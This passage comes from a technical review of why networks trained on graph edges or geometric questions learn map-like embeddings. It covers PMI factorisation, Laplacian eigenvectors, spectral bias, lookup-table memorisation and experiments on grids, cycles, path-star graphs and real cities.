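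Transformers use the softmax loss, for which the best logit of *v* after *u* is log *q*(*v*|*u*) plus any constant that depends only on *u*. The term log *q*(*v*|*u*) equals the PMI of *u* and *v* plus log *P*(*v*), which measures how common *v* is. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) covers both kinds of loss for DeepWalk, a method that treats random walks on a graph as sentences and trains word2vec on them.

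For DeepWalk, the co-occurrences follow from the graph itself. Let *A* be the adjacency matrix and *D* the diagonal matrix of node degrees, so that *D*<sup>−1</sup>*A* contains the probabilities of a random walk's next step and its *r*th power those of the position *r* steps later. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, showed that DeepWalk factorises the matrix

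log [ (vol/*T*) Σ<sub>*r*=1</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (*D*<sup>−1</sup>*A*)<sup>*r*</sup> *D*<sup>−1</sup> ] − log *b*

Here vol is the sum of all degrees, *T* is the number of steps that count as context, *b* is the number of random pairs per real pair, and the logarithm applies to each entry separately. The proof assumes that the graph isn't bipartite, meaning that two colours aren't enough to give the two ends of every edge different colours. A grid is bipartite, but the formula should still hold there because it depends on averages over a long walk, not on where the walk is at a particular step.

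Qiu and colleagues also found that an earlier graph-embedding method, LINE, is the special case *T* = 1, and they derived a more complicated matrix for node2vec, whose walks take the previous node into account when choosing the next. Data made of single edges corresponds to *T* = 1. On a 5×5 grid, the degrees add up to 80, so with *b* = 1 the entry for two adjacent interior cells is log(80/16), or 1.6. For two cells that aren't adjacent, it is log 0, which is minus infinity. No finite embedding can produce this matrix, so for single edges the formula doesn't describe the result of training. The entries are all finite only when *T* is at least 8, the number of steps between opposite corners.

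Even with finite PMI entries, the inner products don't determine the layout. If the input and output matrices are separate, one can stretch the embeddings in any direction and shrink the output vectors to match without changing any logit. The PMI result alone therefore doesn't imply a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, avoid this problem by analysing a special starting point at which the two matrices have the same size and internal shape, and training preserves this balance. They also replace PMI with a close approximation that never goes below −2, so it stays finite for pairs that never co-occur.

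Under these conditions, the solution follows from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix. If *φ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the *k*th eigenvector and *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> its eigenvalue, the *k*th principal component of token *u*'s embedding is √|*λ*<sub>*k*</sub>| *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>(*u*). A low-dimensional embedding keeps only the components with the largest eigenvalues.

The balanced start is a convenient assumption that may not match real training. In Lopardo and colleagues' untied run, the output vectors moved much more than the input vectors early in training.

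### The slowest waves of a 5×5 grid

The strongest components tend to describe the overall shape of the graph. If every node has *d* neighbours, the graph Laplacian is *L* = *dI* − *A*, so the eigenvectors of *A* with the largest eigenvalues are the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest. These eigenvectors vary least between neighbouring nodes. Qiu and colleagues describe DeepWalk's result as a low-rank transformation of a normalised Laplacian.

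On the 5×5 grid, the smallest eigenvalue of *L* is 0 and its eigenvector is constant, so it contains no information about position. The next eigenvalue is 0.382 and occurs twice, once for each axis. One of its two eigenvectors depends only on the row and has the values

0.951, 0.588, 0, −0.588, −0.951

from the top row to the bottom one. The other has the same values from the left column to the right one. Using them as coordinates puts cell (0,0) at (0.951, 0.951) and the central cell at (0, 0), and all 25 cells keep their correct order along both axes.

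The map is squeezed at its edges, where the first two rows are 0.363 apart, compared with 0.588 between the second and third. A square formed by four neighbouring cells in a corner has 38% of the area of one next to the centre. A linear probe would barely reveal this distortion, since a straight line fitted to the five row coordinates still predicts the row numbers with an *R*² of 0.99.

The choice of matrix matters a great deal near the edges, because nodes on a real grid don't all have the same degree, so *A* and *L* have different eigenvectors. For *A*, the values of the corresponding eigenvector down any one column are in the ratio 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, so the outer two rows coincide. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a Laplacian based on *D*<sup>−1</sup>*A* plus its transpose, for which the gap between the outer rows is at most about a third of the next gap. A trained network with squeezed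 or merged outer rows is therefore compatible with the spectral account and need not have learned anything special about the boundary.

### Two dimensions out of a hundred

Earlier theories relied on extra assumptions to explain why training drops the less important eigenvectors. Some assume that the embedding has too few dimensions to keep them all. Others assume a penalty on large weights, training to predict nodes several steps away, or early stopping. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the dimension limit, the penalty and the longer predictions. They trained a network with only an embedding matrix, which also served as the unembedding, on the individual edges of small graphs, using the ordinary softmax loss. Its embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes in the cycle graph (15) or the grid (16). After 2,000 training steps, the network used only two dimensions for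 each graph, and these matched the smoothest eigenvectors.

Researchers call this preference for a few smooth eigenvectors spectral bias. To explain it, Noroozizadeh and colleagues write the change in the embedding matrix *X* as

Δ*X* = *η* *C* *X*, with *C* = (*D*<sup>−1</sup>*A* − *P*) + (*D*<sup>−1</sup>*A* − *P*)<sup>T</sup>

where *P* contains the network's current probabilities. The part of the embedding along an eigenvector of *C* grows if the eigenvalue is positive and shrinks if it is negative. If the initial embeddings are long and nearly orthogonal, every node predicts mainly itself, *P* is close to the identity matrix, and *C* is close to a negative Laplacian. All the directions then shrink except the constant one, and the smooth ones shrink most slowly. As the embeddings become less orthogonal, the eigenvalues rise, and those of the smoothest directions reach zero first. These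 directions stop shrinking while the others fade away.

Very short initial embeddings should produce much the same result through a different mechanism. The default initialization in many language models gives a 100-dimensional vector a squared length of about 0.04. With vectors this short, the network's predictions are almost uniform, so the smoothest directions have positive eigenvalues and grow, while directions that alternate from node to node shrink.

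Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe their derivation as informal. It relies on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which they observed but did not prove. They warn that very long training could make all nodes alike if the constant direction has a slightly positive eigenvalue, as it did in their experiments. They leave open exactly what solution the network reaches and why a wide network uses so few directions.

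For the 15-node cycle, the loss is a convex function of the table of all inner products, so it has no separate local minima. Weight tying restricts the table to those without negative eigenvalues, and 100 dimensions are enough to produce any such table for 15 nodes. Within this set, the loss is lowest when the nodes are evenly spaced around a circle whose squared radius is about 6. Adding any other direction along which the nodes vary would raise the loss, so two dimensions give the best fit this network can achieve.

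This happens because, with weight tying, a node's score for itself is the squared length of its embedding. A high self-score increases the loss, since no node follows itself in the training data. Any direction that raises the scores of neighbours also raises self-scores, on average by at least as much. The difference is smallest for smooth directions, along which neighbouring nodes have almost the same values. Even on the best circle, the model assigns a probability of about 40% to the current node and only about 24% to each of its two neighbours. The same convexity argument applies to grids, but one would have to find the solution numerically.

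This makes the two-dimensional map less mysterious, but also less general. The map is the best available fit because the network cannot give a node a low score for itself without shortening that node's embedding. A network that could do this could give each neighbour a probability of 50% and reduce the loss from about 1.43 to 0.69.

### Zigzags and negative eigenvalues

Negative eigenvalues allow a network to do that. On the 15-node cycle, the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix range from 2 down to about −1.96, and the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues nearly alternate between positive and negative from one node to the next. If such a direction counts negatively in the logits, it lowers a node's score for itself and raises its scores for its neighbours. Weight tying without further layers rules this out, because an embedding's inner product with itself can't be negative. With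 separate matrices, the network can give the input and output vectors opposite signs along the direction. With tied matrices, it needs a layer in between to flip the sign.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues use this to explain the zigzag patterns they found in networks with separate matrices or additional layers. The strength of a direction in the embedding depends on |*λ*|, so a negative eigenvalue produces as strong a direction as a positive one of the same magnitude.

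A grid is an extreme case because it is bipartite. Every eigenvector of *A* with eigenvalue *λ* is paired with one with eigenvalue −*λ*, which has the same values but with the signs flipped on the black cells. If a network with separate matrices keeps both with equal strength, a white cell gets the same value twice and a black cell gets a value and its opposite, so the two contributions to their inner product cancel exactly. The embedding then contains two copies of the layout, one for the white cells and one for the black cells, at right angles to each other. The first row of the table of cosines above shows the same pattern after a single update, with 0 for adjacent cells and 0.5 for diagonal ones.

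A linear probe could still find this map, because the smooth directions contain both coordinates and are still present alongside their flipped counterparts. The trained network may also use the colouring. Stan, the maze network with colour-specific attention heads, apparently has separate matrices, so a chessboard direction in its embeddings would fit this account well. Nobody seems to have looked for one.

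Self-edges provide a test because they add 1 to every eigenvalue of *A*, which on the cycle moves the most negative one from −1.96 to −0.96 and the largest from 2 to 3. They also make it less harmful for a node to predict itself. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added self-edges to the training data of a three-layer network with 512 dimensions, the zigzag weakened and the similarities became much smoother. They suggest the same effect could explain why adding statements of identity to training data improved two-step reasoning in another study.

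### Symmetric statistics, latitude and longitude

The waves on a grid resemble structures that researchers have found in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states, and others have found months arranged in a circle. Karkada and colleagues trace such structures to a symmetry in ordinary text. Their theory assumes that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the things they name:

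*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) *K*(distance between *i* and *j*)

For months, January and March would co-occur as often as June and August, after allowing for how common each word is. The co-occurrence matrix then has the same entries along each diagonal, wrapping around at the end of the year. As on any lattice without a boundary, the eigenvectors are therefore sine and cosine waves, and *K* affects only their amplitudes. The two slowest waves place the months on a circle, and the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions. If the matrix entries fall off exponentially over a length *σ*, the amplitude of a wave with frequency *k* is proportional to

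√(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*²*k*²))

so the slow waves are the strongest.

Years and places don't wrap around, which changes the waves near the ends. Karkada and colleagues solve the one-dimensional case on a line from −1 to 1. With *σ* = 1, the slowest wave is proportional to sin(2.03*x*), which at five evenly spaced points gives −0.90, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 0.90. The points near the ends are squeezed together even more than in the Laplacian map of the 5×5 grid, and the wave peaks between the last two points and then starts to fall.

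A probe can easily decode a coordinate from such waves because a few of them add up to a good approximation of a straight line. On a line that wraps around, the slowest pair of waves accounts for 61% of the variance in position, and the three slowest pairs for 83%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the remaining error falls at least as fast as 1/*r* in one dimension and 1/√*r* in two, where *r* is the number of principal components given to the probe. Halving the error bound for latitude and longitude therefore takes about four times as many components. The proof covers regular lattices that wrap around, so it is only a guide for real maps.

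They tested the geographic case on the 48 contiguous US states. They computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states aren't evenly spaced, using a model in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between two states' centres. They compared the results with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, a text-embedding model with 308 million parameters and the hidden states of the language model Gemma 2 2B. In each case, the leading components varied slowly across the map, much as in the theoretical model. For Gemma, they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated one-token names from two-token names, such as West Virginia.

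The comparison is visual, and almost any similarity that declines with distance produces slow waves, so the match is only weak evidence about the exact cause. For Gemma, the comparison also uses hidden states after a prompt, not token embeddings. Still, the match suggests that latitude and longitude can be decodable without any geographical reasoning by the language model. If nearby places appear together in text more often than distant ones, training on word pairs alone is enough to make coordinates decodable.

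The map need not come from the co-occurrences of the places themselves. Karkada and colleagues removed all statistical association between the 12 months from their Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so December and January remain similar through the words they both occur with. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

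Maze networks have no such supply of other words. The theoretical guarantee of robustness applies when few entries are deleted relative to the vocabulary, and deleting all co-occurrences among 49 cells would leave a maze network with nothing spatial to learn from. Removing a few edges should do less damage, because each cell still has other neighbours that indicate its position.

For grid worlds, the symmetry assumption is plausible away from the edges, where a step to the right is as common in one place as in another. It also holds roughly for mazes whose walls change at random. It doesn't hold for path-star graphs or the irregular graphs that Khona and colleagues used. The symmetry explains why the components are regular waves, but the map doesn't depend on it, because a graph without the symmetry also has smooth eigenvectors.

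Negative eigenvalues are a complication here too. The main results of Karkada and colleagues assume there are none, but about half of the eigenvalues in their Wikipedia data were negative. They show that the waves still appear if the positive and negative parts of the matrix each have the symmetry. Negative eigenvalues may also be less of a problem in ordinary text than in maze data, because Karkada and colleagues count co-occurrences between words up to 16 positions apart. With single edges on a grid, each positive eigenvalue of *A* has a negative counterpart of the same size.

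### What deeper networks leave unexplained

Transformers also have layers between the embedding and the unembedding, so they can store edges as associative memory in a middle matrix *W* that works as a lookup table. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (Shi and Cao, 2025) analyses an example, a one-layer transformer trained to predict random walks on a circle. Every node had a fixed one-hot vector, so no map could form in the embeddings. Shi and Cao proved that attention learns to select the walker's current position and that the value matrix becomes proportional to the true table of next-step probabilities, so the network predicts as accurately as possible.

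Training can therefore store the same neighbour statistics in a weight matrix if the embeddings are frozen. When both the embeddings and the matrix can change, theories of networks without a middle matrix don't predict how training divides the information between them. The convexity argument for the circle doesn't apply either, because it depends on weight tying to keep negative eigenvalues out of the logit matrix. With a middle matrix, negative eigenvalues are possible, so a circle is no longer the best fit, and a lookup table can predict the neighbours much more accurately.

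The experiments suggest that training does divide the information differently. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found tidier maps in their smallest networks than in transformers, and on the cycle, a network with one more layer spread its embeddings over more than two dimensions. They conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias, mixed with some associative storage that distorts the map. The middle matrix also couples the eigenvectors, so one can't follow the growth of each direction separately, as one can in the smaller network. How much of a graph a deeper network stores in each way is still unknown.

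Even the pull between adjacent cells may depend on the architecture. With a middle matrix, the update moves *x*<sub>*u*</sub> towards *Wx*<sub>*v*</sub> rather than *x*<sub>*v*</sub>. If *W* is random at the start, these directions are unrelated, so a network with tied matrices should at first behave like one with separate matrices, where diagonal cells become similar but adjacent cells do not. Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so replace *W* with *I* + *W*. The identity part restores the direct pull between neighbours. This would fit the zigzags that Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw in a network without residual connections, and the gradual decline in similarity around the cycle in their small transformer. A simple test would be to remove the residual connections from a transformer trained on a grid and compare the similarity of adjacent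 cells with that of diagonal cells early in training.

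## Whether the map needs a navigation objective or limited capacity

A network with a layer between its embedding and its unembedding can store edges in a lookup table, yet its embeddings often form a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible explanations and concluded that none of them accounts for the map. The explanations were that the network has to find routes, that it lacks the capacity to store the table, that gradient descent finds the table more slowly than the map, and that the map is more compact than the table.

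### Training without routes

A network can form the map without practice at finding routes. On the large path-star graphs, training on single edges alone made the embeddings of each arm's leaf and first node similar. This pattern was clearer in Mamba, a sequence model without attention, than in the transformer. Maps also formed on four small graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues used only for edge training: a path-star graph with four arms, a 4×4 grid, a 15-node cycle and an irregular graph in two separate pieces.

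They then tested whether a map learned from edges is good enough to navigate by. They trained a network on the edges of a large path-star graph, then fine-tuned it on routes to some of the leaves, without any more edges. Accuracy on the held-out leaves briefly rose high, then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the known tendency of fine-tuning to damage stored facts, which is why their main experiments mix edges and routes throughout training.

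Although reporting a momentary peak usually overstates a method's performance, luck can't explain a high peak here, because a random guess is right only once in several thousand attempts. The fine-tuning routes contain none of the nodes in the held-out arms except the root, so they can hardly have made those nodes' embeddings similar. The similarity within those arms must have come from the edges.

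A route objective could still make a map stronger, but the published heatmaps for the two kinds of training don't include a number for comparing them.

### Room for a lookup table

If a network lacks room for a lookup table, it should fail to memorise the edges when its embeddings are frozen. Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values and left one trainable layer between them and the output. The networks still memorised every edge of the small graphs, so they had room for a lookup table. Yet a map formed when the embeddings were trainable and the set-up was otherwise the same.

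The clearest case is a simple network with 512-dimensional embeddings, trained on the 15-node cycle. Its middle matrix has 262,144 entries, while the cycle has only 30 directed edges. The network was trained without weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The geometric margin was still 7.87, so the similarities between embeddings were enough to reconstruct the cycle.

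For the large graphs, the argument rests on theory. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) showed in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a single *d*×*d* matrix can store nearly *d*² associations between random embeddings, apart from logarithmic factors. With 384 dimensions, *d*² is about 147,000, and a path-star graph of 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 directed edges. These numbers are close enough that the logarithmic factors could determine whether the edges fit. The single-matrix result also assumes that no two inputs share an answer, but 10,000 nodes in this graph have the root as a neighbour.

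Twelve transformer layers of this width have about 21 million weights, so I still expect the table to fit. But nobody has shown that the large network memorises its edges with frozen embeddings, and its training included some weight decay. The direct evidence against limited capacity comes from graphs with at most a few dozen nodes.

### How quickly each kind of memory forms

Gradient descent might also settle on a map because it reaches one sooner. For the lookup table, one can work out how soon that could be. Suppose the embeddings are fixed and the logit is Φ(*u*)<sup>T</sup>*W*Φ(*v*). If the loss is simply minus the sum of the logits over all edges, its gradient with respect to *W* is

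−Σ<sub>(*u*,*v*) ∈ edges</sub> Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)<sup>T</sup>

Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step in the opposite direction therefore adds exactly the lookup table to *W*. The table works immediately because the embeddings start out nearly orthogonal.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found almost the same speed with the ordinary softmax loss. With 512 dimensions and frozen embeddings, two training steps were enough to rank every node's neighbours first on all the small graphs. With trainable embeddings, the map took about 100 steps to appear on the small path-star graph, and about 200 in their wider set of runs.

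However, the two sets of runs used different learning rates. The table formed in two steps at a rate of 0.1, which was too high for a map to form, and the maps appeared at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. In narrower networks with 32 dimensions and a rate of 0.01, the table took roughly 500 steps to form on the path-star graph and the grid. For the cycle, the paper lists about 10,000 steps at that rate, even with 512 dimensions. Some of these numbers may just be the lengths of the training runs, but they make the contrast between 2 and 100 steps look less general.

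The criteria for completeness also differ. The table counts as complete when the right neighbours have the highest scores, however small the lead, and the map when a pattern is visible in the similarities. A network whose embeddings can change doesn't necessarily start by building the same table as a frozen network, because its embeddings change from the first training step.

The experiment shows that a wide network can easily learn a table, so the difficulty of finding one is a poor explanation for the map in wide networks. It remains a possible explanation in narrow networks with lower learning rates.

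### Counting bits and weights

A preference for compact solutions would favour the map if the map took fewer bits to describe than a lookup table. For a graph with *V* nodes and *E* edges, a lookup table has to store one node per edge, which takes *E* log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits, or twice that if it stores both directions. A map with *m* dimensions and Δ distinguishable positions along each takes *Vm* log<sub>2</sub> Δ bits.

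On a cycle, *m* is 2 and Noroozizadeh and colleagues set Δ to half the number of nodes. On a path-star graph, giving each arm its own dimension would be very wasteful. But directions that are only nearly orthogonal suffice, and the number of dimensions these require grows with the logarithm of the number of arms. With 10,000 arms of five nodes, that suggests about 13 dimensions with five positions each. The formulas then give these totals in bits:

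| Graph | Table, one direction | Table, both directions | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-star, 50,000 nodes | 780,000 | 1,560,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Cycle, 15 nodes | 59 | 117 | 87 |

The path-star map would need more than 13 in practice, because that figure leaves out a constant factor. Neither graph gives the map a large enough advantage to explain why it prevails.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues make a similar comparison for the size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. They require every neighbour's logit to exceed every non-neighbour's by at least 1. A table can meet this requirement with weights of size √*E*, or √(2*E*) for both directions, while a map needs at least about √*V*. If *E* and *V* are nearly equal, the map's weights are smaller by at most a factor of √2. That advantage disappears when the training data contains each edge in only one direction,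 yet a map still formed on the small graphs.

This argument is weaker for graphs with more edges per node. A 7×7 lattice has 84 edges and 49 cells, so the bound is 13 for the table and 7 for the map. For the 200-node graphs of Khona and colleagues, which have about 1,000 one-way edges, the bounds are about 32 and 14. Compactness could therefore still be a factor in grids and denser graphs, which include most of the field's spatial tasks.

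The accounting favours the table by leaving out its embeddings, although weight decay acts on those too. It also favours the map by ignoring that a node is at least as similar to itself as to its neighbours, which an accurate network has to correct somehow. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe their proof as informal.

### Settings that strengthen or remove the map

A map may not always form, even with four causes ruled out. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the 512-dimensional network on the 15-node cycle for 10,000 steps under different conditions. The starting values for the embeddings had a standard deviation of either 0.02, their default, or 1, the default for embeddings in the software library PyTorch.

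| Spread of starting values | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Map, margin 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker map |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | No map, margin −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | Clearer map |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | Map with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | Map with zigzags |

A negative margin can be misleading on its own, but here the embeddings also stayed nearly orthogonal and spread evenly over the graph's eigenvectors. The networks in the second and third rows had the same edges, architecture and learning rate and differed only in their starting values, yet one formed a map and the other a lookup table.

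The size of the starting vectors offers a simple explanation. With AdamW, the paper's listed optimiser, each entry moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.0001, an entry can move by about 1 over 10,000 steps. This is fifty times the typical starting value in the second row but only about equal to the one in the third, and few entries would move in the same direction throughout. Large random embeddings therefore stay close to where they began, and the middle matrix has to store the edges. A higher learning rate lets the embeddings move farther. Weight decay of 10 at a rate of 0.0001 removes about a thousandth of each weight per step, which would leave less than 1% of the random start by the end.

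Noroozizadeh and colleagues draw a parallel with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later. Weight decay and small initial weights also encourage grokking. Some researchers connect grokking with a shift away from "lazy" learning, in which the weights barely change. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call that connection contentious because building a lookup table, unlike lazy learning, requires the weights to change a lot.

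Self-edges, which weaken the zigzags, and network depth also matter. Edge direction matters too, at least for finding routes on the large path-star graphs. Transformers given only edges pointing towards the root learned to write routes from leaf to root on the smaller of these graphs, but not from root to leaf. Each node has only one possible next step towards the root, so the leaf-to-root task needs no map, and success at it reveals little about the embeddings.

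### When tokens outnumber dimensions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, took a different view of capacity. In their task, each token stands for a list of yes-or-no values, one for each concept, so eight concepts give 256 tokens. The distance between two tokens is the number of concepts on which they differ. This is the graph distance on a hypercube whose edges join tokens that differ on one concept. The network receives a set of tokens and has to output a hidden answer. Tokens close to the answer are more likely to appear in the set.

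Their network had one attention layer and a single matrix for embedding and unembedding. If there were more dimensions than tokens, the embeddings could stay frozen at their random starting values. The value matrix then acted as a lookup table, which links each token to those one concept away. If there were fewer dimensions than tokens, the network needed trained embeddings for better accuracy. The inner product of two different tokens then fell roughly in a straight line with their distance:

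*x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *x*<sub>*s*</sub> ≈ *b* − *a* × distance(*t*, *s*)

with *a* positive. Jiang and colleagues also proved that this relation is exact, under certain assumptions, if the value matrix is the identity and the network predicts the right probabilities. Removing the lookup table thus produces a map here too.

On this account, the map matters only when embeddings are too short to be orthogonal. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject that, and their 512-dimensional maps of small graphs are good evidence against it. Separating what a network needs from what training produces resolves part of the dispute. A wide network can work well with frozen embeddings, so it can do without a map, but this result leaves open how training would have changed the embeddings if they hadn't been frozen.

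The large path-star experiments don't settle the matter, because they embed 50,000 nodes in 384 dimensions, which is too few by this standard. The maze network hallway is more relevant, because it has 128 dimensions for a few dozen cells and shows at least a short-range spatial trend. A model with too few dimensions for orthogonal embeddings can also still have room for a table. With 256 tokens and 100 dimensions, the value matrix has 10,000 entries, while the hypercube has 2,048 directed edges. Overlap between the embeddings makes such a table noisier, and training the embeddings may reduce the errors.

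Unlike edge training, the hypercube task also uses prompts that contain tokens at many distances from the answer, with closer tokens appearing more often. Because this data already includes graded distances, the maps that form from single edges are more surprising.

### Many facts about each token

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues), a follow-up from May 2026, gives capacity a larger role. It studies networks that store several random facts about each of 4,096 subjects. Each relation, like "birthplace" or "occupation", assigns each subject a different answer from a shared list. In graph terms, each subject has one outgoing edge per relation.

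With 16 relations, a one-layer transformer memorised everything with 128 dimensions when its embeddings were trainable, but needed 512 when they were frozen. Ravfogel and colleagues then used eight relations and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With trainable embeddings, the smallest sufficient dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects if the middle layer had a fixed width, and in proportion to the square root of the number of subjects if that layer widened along with the embeddings.

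So only structured embeddings work in a certain range of widths, though they do not necessarily save parameters overall. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that about *R* log *N* dimensions suffice for *R* relations and *N* subjects, but the total number of parameters stays similar because the embedding matrix now holds the facts. This agrees with the counting argument for sparse graphs.

The structure also appears when capacity is not scarce. In every trainable network with enough capacity, linear probes could read the answers almost perfectly from the embeddings of subjects they had not seen, even at widths where frozen embeddings would also have worked. A further experiment supports the idea that the facts are in the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, invented new facts, and calculated subject embeddings to match them. The network answered many questions about the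 new facts without further training, so its middle layer had learned to select an answer from an embedding rather than just store the old facts.

This is strong evidence that training puts edges into embeddings, but weaker evidence about whether the embeddings form a map. Each subject's embedding is roughly a sum of vectors for its direct answers. Because the facts are random, the graph has no rows, columns or other simple overall shape, and the probes test only single steps. The result most resembles neighbour similarity, which an embedding can have even if it encodes only local structure.

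According to the same study, a network that follows *k* relations between random facts in one pass must either store a large number of facts in its layers or have embeddings big enough for about *R*<sup>*k*</sup> possible answers. With four relations (*R* = 4) and five steps (*k* = 5), that is 1,024 answers per subject. On an open grid, five moves north, south, east or west can end in only 36 different cells. A grid is therefore far easier to summarise in a short vector than a random graph, and success on grids or path-star graphs is weak evidence that a model can map graphs without such regularity.

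### What the tests leave open

Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the term "memorisation puzzle" for the remaining question of why training produces a map when a lookup table would also fit the data, is easier to find and needs about the same capacity. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, they write that they don't yet know. The work on random facts gives a possible mechanism for structured embeddings and shows that gradient descent finds it, but does not prove why gradient descent leads to it rather than to a lookup table when both are possible.

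A subtler form of simplicity could still explain the map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues name flatness as a candidate. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. A map and a table with equally large weights could differ in flatness, but nobody has measured this for the small graphs.

Another candidate explanation comes from matrix completion, where a network fills in missing entries of a table. Gradient descent on a product of several matrices tends to find solutions with few strong directions, much like the maps on the cycle and the grid. Noroozizadeh and colleagues doubt that this applies, because edge training specifies every entry. They concede that the data may not fix the logits themselves, in which case gradient descent could still tend toward such solutions.

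I take this kind of explanation seriously because of the researchers' own results on starting values. At a low learning rate, the map disappeared when they made the starting embeddings larger. Switching off weight decay and dropout removes two explicit pressures but leaves the starting embeddings small. The tests also remove one pressure at a time, mostly on very small graphs, so they can't exclude several weak pressures acting together.

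## How the geometry differs between tasks and tokenisations

In the experiments on edges and routes, neighbouring places always appeared side by side in the training data, and every place had its own token. Researchers can change both conditions without moving any of the places, to test whether a map is an artefact of the task or the data format.

### Seven kinds of question about the same cities

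Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants as a fixed world, with longitude and latitude as flat coordinates. Each city has a random number between 0 and 9999, which reveals nothing about its location. The network never receives the coordinates, only questions and answers based on them, such as

dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769

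for two cities 76.9 degrees apart on the flat map. There are seven kinds of question, or tasks, with a million examples of each. Park trained small six-layer transformers on them from scratch, at first on one task at a time.

Park samples the cities for each question at random, so nearby cities should appear together no more often than distant ones. A network therefore can't use co-occurrence, the simplest source of a map, and can learn where a city is only from the answers.

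Even the answers don't fully determine the layout, which could change in any way that left every answer the same. For example, doubling every east–west distance and halving every north–south one changes no triangle's area. The table lists these changes, which follow from plane geometry, next to the shapes Park found when plotting each network's vectors for the cities.

| Task | Changes that leave all answers the same | Shape after training on this task alone |
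|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Shifting, rotating, mirroring | Threads |
| Perimeter of a group of cities | As for distance | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Angle formed by three cities | As for distance, plus resizing | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Area of a triangle | As for distance, plus stretching or shearing that preserves area | Arcs |
| Compass direction (one of eight) | Shifting, resizing | Separate clusters |
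| Whether a city lies inside a group of others | As for distance, plus any stretching or shearing | Diffuse cloud |
| Whether two line segments cross | As for distance, plus any stretching or shearing | None, because training failed |

Distances and perimeters constrain the layout of the cities equally, yet the embeddings formed threads in one task and a sheet in the other. The information in the answers therefore doesn't determine the shape by itself. How the network computes an answer, or how often each city appears in training, must also matter. The shape hardly changed after the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving.

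### A map without a token for each city

The spatial structure of these networks is in their hidden states. The text is split into single characters, so the number of city 4879 becomes four digit tokens. The digit 7 has one embedding, shared by all cities with a 7 in their number, which are scattered across the world. Ten digit embeddings with 128 entries each also couldn't store the positions of 5,075 cities. Park joined the fifth layer's outputs at the last digit of the number and at the punctuation mark after it into a vector of 256 entries.

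The world is the same in every prompt, as with an in-weights graph, but the map can't be in the token embeddings because no token stands for a place. The layers have to store the locations and retrieve the right one after the network has read every token of a city's number. Park chose this format because language models also have to handle names that span several tokens. He writes that a token for each city would have made learning easier, and that such details changed the results qualitatively in preliminary experiments. He didn't publish a comparison, so it is unknown whether the threads and sheets would also appear in the embeddings of dedicated city tokens.

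Park fitted linear probes on 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others. The probes recovered the coordinates with an *R*² close to 1.0 in models trained on any task except segment crossing, so the maps from the other six tasks look the same by this measure.

A second measure gives a different picture. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables of inner products between all cities in two networks. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, computed from centred vectors, then

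CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖)

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, reflection or uniform resizing, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Between networks trained on different single tasks, CKA was as low as 0.48, even without counting the failed crossing task. The distance task stood out as the least similar to the rest.

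Probes can recover coordinates perfectly from two networks even when the networks' alignment is low. Suppose both networks contain the same map, and each has an equally strong component unrelated to the map or to the other network's component. Probes would recover the coordinates perfectly from both, but CKA would be 0.5. Doubling one axis of a square map and halving the other would lower CKA to 0.75 without affecting a probe. The embeddings learned from six tasks on one world therefore contain the same information about location but differ in which vectors are close together.

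### Training on several tasks at once

The networks became much more alike when Park trained each of them on two tasks. Every pair of two-task networks had a CKA above 0.84, even when the two networks had no task in common. With three tasks, the average CKA stayed at around 0.85 in the later layers. Networks trained on the same pair of tasks from different random starting values had a CKA of at least 0.89. No network had learned segment crossing as its only task, but networks could learn it alongside any other task.

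In the network trained on all seven tasks, location had become one of the strongest patterns in the vectors, and the top principal components showed a recognisable world map without a probe.

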